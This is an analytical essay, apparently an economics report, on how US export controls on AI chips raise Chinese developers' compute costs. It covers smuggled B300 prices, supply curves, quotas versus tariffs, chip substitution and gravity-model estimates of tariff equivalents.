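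Becker, Murphy and Grossman also showed that tougher enforcement increases total spending on a banned good when the elasticity of demand is below one. The price of a B300 server tripled between April and December, so Chinese buyers spent more on smuggled B300s unless the quantity fell by about two-thirds or more. If spending rose, enforcement could have reduced China's compute while making smuggling a bigger business.

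Legal sales can limit what smugglers charge. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Smuggling* (1973), Jagdish Bhagwati and Bent Hansen showed that while some buyers still import a good legally and pay the tariff, smuggled goods sell for about the same price as taxed ones, because nobody will pay a smuggler more. Legal H200 sales could have limited the price of smuggled AI chips in this way. With the 25 percent tariff on its cards, an H200 server costs about $540,000 and delivers 44 percent of a B300 server's 16-bit speed. If Chinese developers could have bought as many H200s as they wanted at that price, none would have paid more than about $1.4 million for a B300 server to train models. The price of a B300 server passed that level between June and September, when few H200s were reaching Chinese data centres.

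Lack of support raises m, but it also lowers the price buyers will pay. If a smuggled server delivers a tenth less compute than a supported one, December's m rises from 4.1 to 4.6. Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in saying so, argues that data centres built from smuggled chips make no technical or economic sense, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

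Ordinary middlemen seem to take little of the premium. One told Caijing that he had agreed to a fee of about $5,000 a server, less than one percent of the price. The larger margins go to traders who own the hardware.

### How far to trust a quoted price

Nearly all of these figures are asking prices. Hindustan Times, citing the New York Post, reports that reporters could not verify online listings and that many sellers may be middlemen or scammers. Its prices match those Ferreira attributes to the Washington Post, so the two sets of prices may not be independent. Caijing followed a middleman who spent two months looking for B300s in Shenzhen without completing a sale. One night he joined 40 or 50 people waiting outside a hotel for a seller, and everyone he asked was also a middleman.

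Buyers who order in advance pay much less than those who want a server at once. A contract dated 8 September, which Caijing saw, set a price of 10.3 million yuan for delivery in four to eight weeks, while servers available immediately cost more than 15 million. The contract is better evidence than a quote, and its price is probably closer to what a developer building a cluster would pay. At that price m is about 2.3, not 3.1. The price includes China's 13 percent value-added tax, and a buyer that can reclaim the tax would pay about 9.1 million yuan, which lowers m to 2.0.

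However, advance orders often fail. A middleman explained that a seller who had promised a server for 7 million yuan might find it worth 13 million on arrival. Even after paying a 30 percent penalty, the seller would make three to four million yuan more by selling it to somebody else. The September contract had a 30 percent penalty for this. If the seller broke the contract and paid the penalty, the buyer could still get a server at September's prices for about 12 million yuan net, well below the 15 million that other buyers were paying. Buyers who paid 15 million must have doubted that sellers would pay the penalty, or have needed the machines immediately.

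Some quoted prices also leave out part of the cost. For example, one seller would supply a server only if the buyer also ordered eight more for later delivery.

Loan documents provide a separate check on grey-market prices. According to Berlinski's *The Serial Number*, Bloomberg found that a Shanghai company had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, the generation that includes the B300, as collateral for a $14 million loan. That is about $194,000 a chip, half the grey-market price of a B300 in December. Banks usually lend less than collateral is worth, so the loan is consistent with a price well above the American one, though the bank may have counted on the borrower's other assets.

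### How many chips arrive

Estimates of how many chips are smuggled have grown a great deal since 2023, when, according to Epoch AI, the Center for a New American Security judged the quantity relatively low. In 2024 a trader showed the New York Times evidence of a single shipment of more than 2,000 chips worth $103 million, or about $50,000 a chip, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*. Other traders said that customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. In 2025 DIGITIMES reported that one distributor had sold several hundred servers for nearly $400 million, and the Financial Times estimated that $1 billion of chips had reached China. If all of that $1 billion had been spent on B200 servers at that summer's prices, it would have bought about 17,600 chips, or roughly 40,000 H100-equivalents.

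Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 is more than 16 times as large. At the B200's Chinese price of about $25,000 per H100-equivalent, that median would be worth about $16 billion, and Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000 about $7 billion. The Financial Times estimate, the New York Times shipment and the alleged Supermicro scheme add up to about $3.6 billion, even if none overlap. Public cases should fall short of the total because smugglers hide what they can, but they do not show whether the total is nearer to $7 billion or $16 billion.

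The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips account for 22 percent of China's AI compute in 2026, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many arrived after prices rose sharply. One trader predicted in late November that the remaining supply would run out within two or three months.

Chips bought earlier keep working after prices rise. A developer that bought B300 servers for 4 million yuan late in 2025 still has an m of about 1.1 on those machines, but for each server it adds in December 2026, it pays about four times as much per usable FLOP as a large American laboratory.

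## Combining the sources: when controls act as a price rise and when as a ceiling

In December 2026 a Chinese developer might be running old servers at an m of 1.1, adding Ascends at 2.5 and bidding for smuggled chips at 4. To estimate what the controls cost the developer, an analyst has to combine all three and check whether enough compute is available at those prices.

### One supply curve from four sources

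The method is to assign each source a price and a capacity (the most compute it can deliver in a given period), then rank the sources from cheapest to most expensive. Electricity grids work the same way, running the cheapest power stations first and adding more expensive ones as demand grows. In the example below, the multipliers are the earlier estimates, rounded, and the capacities are purely illustrative.

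| Source | m against the B300 | Capacity (units) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.1 | 30 | 30 |
| H200 | 2.0 | 20 | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 2.5 | 25 | 75 |
| Smuggled B300s | 4.0 | 15 | 90 |

Suppose Chinese developers would together buy 100 units at the American price, and that their elasticity of demand is 0.5. At a multiplier of m they want 100 × m^(−0.5) units. At 2.0 they want 71, but the sources that cheap can supply only 50. At 2.5 they want 63, and the sources can supply 75. They therefore buy 63 units: everything they can rent, every H200 and about 13 units of Ascends. If a unit costs $1 at the American price, the bill is

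30 × 1.1 + 20 × 2.0 + 13.2 × 2.5 = $106

The last unit costs 2.5 times the American price, a marginal wedge of 150 percent, but the average unit costs only 1.7 times that price, an average wedge of about 70 percent.

Closing the cheaper sources pushes buyers up the curve.

| Sources open | Units bought | m on the last unit | Average m | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 63 | 2.5 | 1.7 | $106 |
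| No rental | 50 | 4.0 | 2.5 | $122.50 |
| No rental and no H200s | 40 | 6.25 | 3.1 | $122.50 |

The marginal multiplier is the right one for predicting whether a developer will enlarge its next cluster, because it measures the cost of the extra chips. The average multiplier shows how much of its budget the developer has already spent. A developer with many cheap leases has more money left for expensive chips than one without. The example bases demand on the marginal price alone, so it slightly understates how many chips a developer with such leases would buy.

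The average stays below the marginal price only if the cheaper sellers don't raise their prices. If every seller in the second row charged 4.0, the bill would be $200, and the extra $77.50 would go to Nvidia and Huawei. Smugglers did raise their prices as supply tightened, but other sellers were slower to do so. A five-year lease, for example, fixes the rent. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) reports that Nvidia was offering Chinese buyers the H200 for about $27,000 early in 2026, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on American online markets, though large American customers may have paid less than $27,000. Nvidia was apparently asking less than its Chinese customers would have paid. At $27,000 a card, the H200's m before the tariff would be about 1.4, well below the 2.0 in the example.

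Using a single curve for the whole country also assumes any spare chip can serve any buyer. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) quotes Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, telling an industry conference in November that China had both a surplus and a shortage of computing power. Supply and demand were mismatched by chip model, time of day and region. Idle chips in one province are of little use to a developer that needs 30,000 linked chips in another, so the curve for large training runs is shorter and steeper than the national one.

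### When the curve turns vertical

The supply curve becomes vertical where a higher price brings no more compute within the period. In the last row of the second table, developers would still want 50 units at an m of 4, but the two remaining sources can deliver only 40, so the control acts as a quantity ceiling.

At a ceiling, the price tag on the last chip understates what the shortage costs. The better measure is the shadow price, which is what a buyer would pay for one more unit. If a buyer would take Q₀ units at the American price and can get only Q, the constant-elasticity formula gives

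shadow m = (Q₀ / Q)^(1/ε)

With Q₀ = 100, Q = 40 and ε = 0.5, the shadow m is 2.5² = 6.25. If smugglers learn what buyers would pay, they will charge close to that, and the average m will rise from 3.1 to 3.9. A state subsidy would mostly change who gets the 40 units.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity. If ε is 1.5, developers facing the same two sources stop at about 25 units, because few of them would pay four times the American price for a smuggled chip. The ceiling of 40 never binds, so a price model works well. The same capacities can therefore act as a ceiling for a laboratory racing to finish a model but only as a price rise for a company considering a new chatbot.

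Limited factory capacity is the most obvious cause of a vertical supply curve. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* cites Benjamin Ho of Maybank, who said in November 2026 that SMIC was operating at 98 percent of capacity. Chinese chip designers can't easily go elsewhere. Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that new American rules make it harder for them to use TSMC and Samsung, and that TSMC has reportedly steered Chinese customers towards its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes.

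Rules can also limit quantity directly. Downing reported that before the American government acted on rentals, Nvidia had required its overseas cloud partners to do at least 51 percent of their business with non-Chinese customers. If the quota applies to capacity, a partner can rent Chinese customers at most 49 chips for every 51 it rents to others, however much they offer. Once it reaches that limit, it can supply more to China only if demand from other customers grows.

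The supply curve for compute may be vertical over one year but slope upward over five, because SMIC can add production lines, smugglers can find new routes, and developers can rewrite software for chips they now avoid. Any claim that the controls impose a ceiling therefore needs to state the period it covers.

### Why a quota is not always a tariff

Trade economists have a standard way to translate a quantity limit into a price. Bhagwati's *Anatomy of Exchange Control Regimes* (1978) describes the proposition that a tariff and a quota have the same real effects and differ only in who receives the money.

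For example, suppose buyers in a country would take 200 units of a good if it were free, and one fewer for each dollar of its price, while foreign sellers will supply any amount at $100. Without restrictions, the country imports 100 units. A 60 percent tariff raises the price to $160 and cuts imports to 40. A quota of 40 units also raises the price to $160, because buyers want 40 units at that price. The implicit tariff is the gap between the domestic and foreign prices as a share of the foreign price, here 60 percent. Under the tariff, the government collects $60 on each of the 40 units. Under the quota, that $2,400 goes to whoever holds the import licences, and with banned chips, much of the equivalent markup goes to smugglers.

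Bhagwati pointed out in 1965 that this equivalence fails when someone has market power. *More on the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas* (1968) covers the cases of a single foreign seller and a single importer. The table applies both cases to the same buyers, $100 cost and 40-unit quota.

| Who has market power | Implicit tariff under the quota | Tariff that would hold imports to 40 |
|---|---|---|
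| Nobody | 60% | 60% |
| One foreign seller | 0% | 20% |
| One importer | 60% | 20% |

With no controls, a single foreign seller would sell 50 units at $150. Under a quota of 40 units, it raises its price to $160. The domestic and import prices are then the same, so the implicit tariff is zero, even though the quota has cut sales by a fifth. Similarly, if Nvidia had raised its Chinese price for the H200 until demand matched the permitted quantity, comparing that price with resale prices in Shenzhen would have shown no effect from the cap. The multiplier m avoids this error because it compares the Chinese price with the American one.

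Even without the quota, a single importer that pays $100 would sell only 50 units at $150, so much of the $60 gap under the quota is its profit margin. A 20 percent tariff would be enough to cut its sales to 40. The Chinese grey market has many traders, but few of them own servers, and those few may be holding stock back for a better price. To the extent that they are, the wedge of about 300 percent on smuggled B300s overstates the tariff that would have the same effect on imports.

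The best-known case in which a quota and an equivalent tariff have different effects is a domestic monopoly. *Monopoly Power in Domestic Production* (Larue, 1995) recounts that a quota leads to a higher domestic price than a tariff that lets in the same quantity of imports. Under a tariff, buyers can always import another unit if the local producer charges too much, but they can't once a quota is full. Huawei gains this kind of power whenever Nvidia's chips are unavailable at any price, although it has Chinese rivals and cannot meet its existing orders.

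Larue adds smuggling, which begins in his model once the gap between domestic and world prices is wide enough. This is a good reason to doubt that a ceiling on chips will remain a strict limit. A B300 server is small for its value, and the more tightly the ceiling binds, the more profitable it is to smuggle one. Smuggling turns part of the vertical supply curve back into a steep slope.

The equivalence between a tariff and a quota also breaks down when demand is uncertain. Suppose demand in the example rises, so buyers want 240 units minus one for every dollar of the price. With the 60 percent tariff, the price stays at $160 and imports double to 80. With the quota, imports stay at 40, the price rises to $200 and the implicit tariff goes from 60 to 100 percent. Chinese demand jumped in 2026. MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen team each reported that token use in February and March was as much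 as six or seven times its December level, according to The Standard. If the controls act as a quota, a wedge measured before such a jump is a poor guide to the wedge after it, even if the controls have not changed.

How a government hands out a quota also matters. Bhagwati describes countries that divided imported raw materials among factories in proportion to their capacity, which encouraged owners to build factories they didn't need. The H200 rules created a similar incentive. Nvidia could sell one H200 in China for every two it sold in the United States, so it could gain from discounting H200s to American customers. IFP doubted that the incentive would raise exports much, because those customers were moving to newer chips.

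Bhagwati also warns of serious bottlenecks when licence holders can't resell what they import. Washington approved only about ten Chinese buyers for the H200. A start-up left off the list might value a chip at several times what Alibaba paid, and no market price would reflect that. Bhagwati concluded that the scope of the equivalence proposition was "strictly limited, almost negligible". It is still useful for expressing a chip shortage in dollars, but a tariff at the resulting rate shouldn't be expected to have the same effects.

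### Choosing between a price and a quantity

When a government is unsure how people will respond, it has to decide whether to fix the price and let the quantity vary or the reverse. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 article, worked out when each is better. With perfect information the two are identical. With uncertainty, the expected advantage of fixing the price is approximately

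v × (C″ + B″) / (2 × C″²)

Here v is the variance of marginal cost, which measures how unsure the government is about it. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises as the activity expands, and B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes. B″ is negative because each extra unit usually brings less benefit than the one before. The government should fix the quantity if marginal benefit falls faster than marginal cost rises.

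Weitzman's main example is clean air, and withholding chips from China has the same structure. The benefit is a lower security risk, and the cost is the value buyers and sellers lose when the sales don't happen. Suppose each chip costs $100 to supply. Chinese buyers want either 180 or 220 chips, minus one for every dollar of price, and Washington doesn't know which. A 60 percent tariff lets in 20 chips if demand is low and 60 if it is high, while a quota of 40 chips lets in 40 in both cases.

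If every exported chip does $60 of harm, the tariff is exactly right, because a chip is exported only when a buyer values it at more than its cost plus the harm. The quota admits 20 too many chips when demand is low and blocks 20 too many when demand is high, and each mistake costs $200. Weitzman's formula gives the same figure. With v = 20² = 400, C″ = 1 and B″ = 0, the tariff's advantage is 400 × 1 / 2 = $200. If instead each additional chip does $2 more harm than the one before, B″ is −2 and the quota is better by $200.

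The argument for a quota is therefore strongest if the harm rises sharply at some threshold. Weitzman mentions the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. The equivalent for chips would be the number that lets one Chinese laboratory match the American ones, which is the question CSIS put at the centre of the policy. If the danger instead grows evenly with every chip, a tariff does better. (These sums count Chinese buyers' losses as a cost of the policy. Washington might count only lost American revenue, which would change the figures.)

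The shape of the curves matters to an analyst forecasting China's compute, as it did to Weitzman's planner. Where supply is flat, the analyst needs the price and the elasticity, and can tolerate some error in the price. With ε at 0.5, overestimating m by 20 percent makes the forecast of compute only about 9 percent too low. Where supply is vertical, the elasticity doesn't affect the quantity, so the analyst needs to count chips, and a 20 percent error in the count causes a 20 percent error in the forecast. But the counts are the weaker evidence. Epoch AI's high estimate of smuggled chips is more than five times its low one.

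The stacked curve uses a price for each source up to its capacity and a ceiling after that, so it doesn't require choosing one or the other. Weitzman also found that when marginal cost rises very steeply, as it does at fixed capacity, controlling price or quantity leads to nearly the same output. By the same logic, a control that adds to the price of a source already at full capacity will hardly change how much that source supplies.

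### How well other chips replace Nvidia's

The stack treats every usable FLOP as interchangeable, but Ascend chips may do some jobs nearly as well as Nvidia's and others badly. Economists describe how readily buyers substitute one good for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two goods that buyers use when their relative price changes by one percent, so a high σ means buyers switch easily.

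The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) cost index gives the cost of a unit of useful work that combines controlled chips, at price p, and alternatives, at price q:

cost = [a × p^(1−σ) + (1 − a) × q^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

The weight a reflects how useful the controlled chips are. With equal weights (a = ½) and both prices equal to 1, the cost is 1. If the controlled chips become unavailable, p is in effect infinite. When σ is above 1, the first term then shrinks to zero and the cost becomes

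m = 2^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 1 or less, the cost grows without limit, because some of the work can't proceed without the controlled chips. Weitzman gives the example of a factory that runs short of a specialised type of ball bearing. All the machines and materials that depend on it stand idle, and the loss far exceeds the value of the bearings.

In the last column of the table, alternatives instead cost 2.5 times as much per usable FLOP, based on the central estimate for the Ascend 910C. A permitted buyer can still buy both kinds of chip but uses few alternatives, so losing the controlled chips costs more.

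| σ | m if alternatives cost the same | m if alternatives cost 2.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | unbounded | unbounded |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 2.5 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1.0 | 2.5 |

If σ is 3 or more, the simple price ratio of 2.5 is close enough. If σ is below 2, the difficulty of substitution matters as much as the price.

Even with unequal weights and prices, m is (1 − s)^(−1/(σ−1)), where s is the share of spending that went to controlled chips before the ban. Nvidia had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times. If that is a share of spending, losing Nvidia altogether would multiply Chinese costs by 1.5 at σ = 3 and by 4.9 at σ = 1.5. These figures are relative to China's costs in 2025, when controls were already in place, so they understate the gap with a permitted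 buyer.

The CES index assumes that a buyer can purchase unlimited alternatives at price q, which is plainly wrong for Ascends in 2026. It can also count the same handicap twice. If an analyst has already reduced u because Huawei's software is poor, the price of 2.5 already includes some of the difficulty of switching, and that part should not lower σ as well.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of σ for AI chips. The most direct evidence would be how the same companies' purchases of Nvidia and Chinese chips changed as the relative price moved. If the price of a B300 tripled relative to an Ascend's and buyers halved the ratio of B300s to Ascends they bought, σ would be about 0.6. If they cut the ratio to a ninth, σ would be 2. This calculation is valid only if buyers could have bought more Ascends. While Huawei has a waiting list, buyers who want to switch mostly can't, so the estimate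 of σ would be too low.

Company budgets avoid part of this problem because they record what buyers intend. Freedom Bunker reports that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and computing services in 2027, and was considering moving as much as half of that to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba was shifting some of its budget to its own chip unit, and ByteDance planned to spend more on its own chips. These plans show that large companies think Chinese chips can do a good part of the work. But the companies were reacting to the threat of losing Nvidia entirely, so their plans are weak evidence of how they would respond to a price 10 or 50 percent higher.

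Engineering evidence could show whether σ differs between inference and training. On 1 December DeepSeek released the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to Freedom Bunker. DeepSeek also published two hours of measurements from live service that compare the Huawei system with an Nvidia Blackwell one. A company already serving customers on Huawei's hardware probably has a high σ for inference. Its σ for training could be much lower, and comparable records of long training runs on both kinds of chip would be the best way to find out. Among Nvidia's chips σ seems to be high, since Chinese buyers in June paid similar amounts per usable FLOP for A100s and B300s.

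### Signs of a ceiling in late 2026

If a market clears through price alone, anyone willing to pay the going rate gets chips promptly, so long queues are a sign that sellers are charging less than buyers would pay and rationing chips some other way. Ho said that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. A wait can be converted into a price because permitted buyers' chips improve in the meantime. If those chips improve by 30 to 49 percent a year, an Ascend with an m of 2.5 when ordered has an m of 3.3 to 3.7 when it arrives a year later. The shadow price may be far higher for a developer that needs the chips now.

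Huawei's pricing also suggests that its supply is at its ceiling, because the price per chip is modest even though there is a year-long queue. Huawei sells a large linked system, the CloudMatrix 384, for $8 million. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research told The Straits Times that this price puts it out of reach for smaller developers. If the name refers to the number of chips, each costs about $21,000 with its networking, which is near the low end of the server prices assumed earlier.

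The evidence on smuggled B300s is more mixed. One Shenzhen reseller had none to offer, but Ferreira reported in late November that buyers could find restricted chips in the city by asking the right person. Delivery took several weeks, compared with more than a year for new Ascends. Buyers with enough money were apparently still getting servers, so this part of the curve was very steep but probably not vertical.

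A price that jumps while the quantity stays the same is the clearest sign of a vertical supply curve. The price of a B300 server tripled between April and December 2026, but nobody has counted how many servers arrived in those months. If arrivals held steady, supply was already at its limit and demand drove the price up. If arrivals halved, the supply curve itself had shifted. Both explanations fit the known prices, but under the first, the crackdown on smuggling would have raised costs without reducing China's compute.

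Observed spending can help distinguish a price rise from a ceiling. If the price elasticity of demand is below 1, a pure price rise increases buyers' total spending, whereas a ceiling can leave them with money they can't spend. Freedom Bunker reports that Tencent's overall 2027 spending looked likely to fall below its 2026 level, and that Alibaba's chief executive said the company could lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. A price rise would also reduce spending if the elasticity were above 1, but Reuters reported that Chinese factories couldn't keep up with demand, which favours the ceiling explanation.

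Sellers who can't or won't raise prices often choose customers based on relationships. Ho thought Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were best placed because they had invested early in domestic data centres and hardware, while start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from their rivals. Tencent also backs the chipmaker Enflame, and Alibaba owns T-Head. Alibaba may turn away a start-up that offers a good price if Alibaba wants the chips for its own models. The shadow m for such a start-up could be several times Alibaba's, so a national average would hide most of the difference.

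On this evidence, supplies of Ascends and licensed H200s were at their ceilings in December 2026, while buyers could still get more smuggled chips by paying more. Rented capacity fell in between because it depended on licences that BIS had not yet decided on. Over the following year, the price model best fits rich companies that can reach the grey market.

### What happens to permitted buyers

The multiplier m has an American price in its denominator, and the controls affect that price too. When the rule on remote access frightened Chinese tenants and their landlords, the chips became available to others. Timothy Zhao of Goldman Sachs estimated that Chinese-linked AI work accounted for 0.5 to 0.75 gigawatts of demand in Southeast Asia, or 15 to 25 percent of the region's live data-centre demand, according to Freedom Bunker. At the 14 kilowatts per server assumed earlier, that would power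 roughly 290,000 to 430,000 B300s.

Rents outside China then fell in at least some places. SpaceX reportedly cut its short-term rates for small clusters of B200s and B300s from $15–15.50 to $10–12 per GPU-hour. Multi-year rates for some advanced chips reportedly fell by 30 to 40 percent within weeks. If permitted buyers in general paid 30 to 40 percent less, m would rise by 43 to 67 percent even if Chinese prices stayed the same. That range would overstate the effect, since the discounts seem concentrated in Southeast Asia and the resale market. The rental indices on Bloomberg had not fallen, and an expert JPMorgan consulted saw no sign that new chips were pushing down the price of older ones.

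A reader can't tell from the price ratio m alone whether a Chinese developer pays more or an American one pays less. How much later China reaches a fixed scale depends on the Chinese price in dollars, while the gap between the two countries depends on the ratio.

Cheap chips in nearby countries also make smuggling more attractive. Freedom Bunker calculates a gap of $225,000 to $280,000 between American and Chinese prices for each B300. If smugglers moved a tenth of the stranded chips into China, they would make a gross profit of about $6 billion to $11 billion. The rule therefore cut one source of Chinese compute but increased the potential supply of smuggled chips.

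Legal sales to China work in the opposite direction, because factories that make chips for China can't use the same capacity for Americans. IFP estimated the trade-off for the H200 from its memory. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 uses eight of the same type, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would have supplied 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic, each H200 sent to China forfeits

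0.75 × 2.3 = 1.7

H200s' worth of American compute. IFP puts the loss higher still, at nearly 2.6, if the displaced chip is Microsoft's Maia 200.

IFP describes these figures as maximums because they assume that memory makers can't increase output. If only a fraction f of the memory would otherwise have gone into B200s, America loses 1.7 × f units of compute for each unit China gains, so its loss exceeds China's gain only if f is above about 59 percent. IFP had good reasons to think f was high in 2026. All three big memory suppliers had sold out their production for the year, and TSMC's customers wanted three times its 3-nanometre capacity, with some offering double the usual price. In March, Nvidia moved capacity from the H200 to its newer Rubin chips while it waited for Beijing's approval.

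The argument doesn't apply to chips that already exist. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock late in 2025, and its sales of Hopper chips outside China had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025. IFP found only weak evidence that selling that stock to China would deprive Americans of anything, although it noted that some might want the chips at $27,000. Exports from either stock or new production lower m by reducing what China pays, but exports from new production lower it further by making compute scarcer for everyone else. That scarcity would last until the memory makers' new plants open, which IFP did not expect before 2027.

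## Estimating a tariff equivalent from trade and price data

The multipliers so far come from pricing individual chips. Trade economists more often start from national statistics and infer a barrier's tariff equivalent, the tariff that would have had the same effect, from prices or from the shortfall in trade. The three standard methods are comparing prices in two markets, predicting trade with a gravity model, and simulating the barrier in a model of the world economy.

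Any estimate of a tariff equivalent needs a baseline, because trade is expensive even without controls. Anderson and van Wincoop (2004), in *Trade Costs*, estimate that getting a typical good from a foreign factory to a buyer in a rich country costs 170 percent of its production cost. Transport adds 21 percent, crossing the border 44 percent and local distribution 55 percent, and the three multiply (1.21 × 1.44 × 1.55 = 2.7). Tariffs and other policy barriers make up only about 8 points of the border cost. An estimate that counts every difference between two countries as the effect of policy will therefore be far too high.

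### The price gap

The simplest method is to calculate the implicit tariff, which is the price gap as a share of the free price, after allowing for freight, taxes and ordinary dealers' margins. In 1991, for example, American sugar supports were equivalent to a 125 percent tariff. For a B300 server that costs $3 million in China and $550,000 in the United States, the gap is 445 percent. The wedge in m is smaller because m also includes running costs.

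Sugar suits the method because one tonne is much like another. Anderson and van Wincoop consider it most convincing for goods that trade in busy, well-organised markets, and they warn about poorly matched goods, exchange rates from the wrong date, and sellers who raise their own prices to capture the value of a quota. Where no dealer quotes a price, some researchers divide the value of a shipment by the number of units in it, but Anderson and van Wincoop call the results very crude.

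Average prices per card would give a misleading tariff equivalent for chips. An H20 cost about a quarter as much as an H200 in 2025, so comparing their average prices would imply a subsidy of 75 percent, even though each unit of speed cost about 1.7 times as much on the H20. Average prices also mislead over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the release prices of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled about every five years, while their 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. A customs series would therefore show chips getting 15 percent more expensive each year while each unit of speed got about 29 percent cheaper.

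Del Sozzo and colleagues' ratios of total processing performance (TPP) per dollar give a price gap adjusted for performance, and subtracting one from a ratio gives the equivalent tariff. The B300 offers 2.57 times the TPP per dollar of the H200, so a 157 percent tariff on the B300 would cancel its advantage. Measured by 16-bit speed per dollar, the equivalent tariff is 65 percent. For a buyer limited to the H20, the equivalents are 416 percent by TPP and 230 percent by 16-bit speed. These figures use release prices, so they reflect only the performance limits and exclude any markup from scarcity or smuggling.

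### Predicting trade with a gravity model

If no reliable price exists, an economist can ask how much trade should have taken place. The gravity model predicts that two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if the obstacles between them are high. Its modern form, which Anderson and van Wincoop helped to establish, is

X = (Y × E / W) × (t / (P × Π))^(1−σ)

X is the value of trade from a selling country to a buying country, Y is the seller's output, E is the buyer's spending and W is world output. Without obstacles to trade, the buyer would divide its spending among sellers in proportion to their shares of world output. The term t is one plus the cost of trading between the two countries, as a fraction of the price. P is the average trade cost the buyer faces with all its partners, Π is the same average for the seller, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between goods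 from different countries. The averages matter because a buyer responds to relative costs. If every foreign supplier became 20 percent more expensive, the buyer would have little reason to switch from one to another.

Researchers then collect trade figures for many pairs of countries over many years and run a regression with a separate constant for each seller in each year, each buyer in each year and each pair of countries. These constants account for economic size, average trade costs and lasting features such as distance. The remaining variation shows how far trade between two countries departs from its usual level while a barrier is in force. The ratio of actual to predicted trade is r.

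Turning r into a tariff requires the trade elasticity, θ, which measures how strongly buyers move away from a supplier whose price rises relative to its rivals'. (It is not the ε of earlier sections. A driver may abandon a petrol station that raises its price and still drive just as far, so θ can be high while ε is low.) A tariff at rate T multiplies trade by (1 + T)^(−θ). Setting that equal to the observed share gives

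r = (1 + T)^(−θ)

and raising both sides to the power −1/θ gives

tariff equivalent T = r^(−1/θ) − 1

| Trade remaining (r) | θ = 2 | θ = 5 | θ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 15% | 8% |
| 10% | 216% | 58% | 29% |
| 1% | 900% | 151% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 3,062% | 298% | 115% |

In the gravity equation above, θ is σ − 1. Anderson and van Wincoop conclude from a range of studies that σ is probably between 5 and 10, which makes θ 4 to 9. They also warn that the tariff equivalent is about nine times larger at σ = 2 than at σ = 10, but that ratio applies to small barriers. If only a tenth of trade remains, the tariff equivalent is 900 percent at σ = 2 and 29 percent at σ = 10, a ratio of 31. The elasticity therefore matters far more for a barrier like a chip ban than for the modest barriers that economists usually study.

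Finer data tend to give higher elasticities. Anderson and van Wincoop cite a study by David Hummels in which σ rose from 4.8 for broad groups of products to 8.3 for narrow ones, since buyers switch more easily between two brands of television than between electronics and furniture. They recommend using the elasticity at the level where firms compete. For AI chips, this may mean using a lower elasticity, because a developer whose software runs on Nvidia's platform can't easily switch brands.

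A rough calculation for Nvidia shows how much the estimate depends on these choices. Its licensed sales to China were about 2 percent of its revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If Chinese buyers would have taken 20 percent of its output without controls, r is 0.1, and the tariff equivalent is 58 percent at θ = 5 and 216 percent at θ = 2. If they would have taken 30 percent, the estimates rise to 72 and 287 percent. All four are well below the 445 percent gap in server prices. With r = 0.1, a gap that large implies a θ of about 1.4, well below the usual range. Chinese developers probably find Nvidia's chips unusually hard to replace, and licensed sales probably miss much of what they buy.

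### Why the formula fails when trade stops

As r approaches zero, T grows without limit whatever the value of θ, and at r = 0 the formula divides by zero. The formula assumes that some buyer will always pay, however high the price, but real buyers stop at some point. In the earlier example of a good that costs $100, a 100 percent tariff is enough to end all imports, and any higher tariff would also end them. Once trade has stopped, we can tell from the data only that the barrier was at least 100 percent.

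Zero trade is weak evidence of a barrier, since a small market may not justify the fixed costs of entering it. Anderson and van Wincoop cite research on 173 countries which found that in 58 percent of cases importers bought a product from fewer than a tenth of the available suppliers.

Nvidia's licensed shipments to China stopped in November 2026, so the formula would give an infinite tariff equivalent for them, although Chinese developers could still buy smuggled B300s.

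### What studies of sanctions have found

Economists have applied the gravity method to sanctions many times. *On the Effects of Sanctions on Trade and Welfare* (Felbermayr, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2019) uses a database of sanctions from 1950 to 2015. It finds no significant effect on trade when all kinds of sanctions are pooled, including travel bans and asset freezes. Trade sanctions alone reduced trade by about 14 percent, which the paper converts to a tariff of 2.5 percent by dividing by σ = 6. Dividing by σ − 1, as the gravity equation suggests, gives 3.1 percent. Dividing by σ is correct if the trade data record quantities, and dividing by σ − 1 is correct if they record the buyer's spending.

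The effect varies widely around the average. Complete bans on trade in both directions had a significant effect, while partial ones did not. Export restrictions, which are more relevant to chips, reduced trade whether they were complete or partial. For Iran, Felbermayr and colleagues estimated the effect for each trading partner separately and found a positive one for the United Arab Emirates, which they read as a possible sign of evasion. They also found that arms embargoes were associated with more trade. The embargoes are unlikely to have caused this, so the regression may reflect something else about the countries involved.

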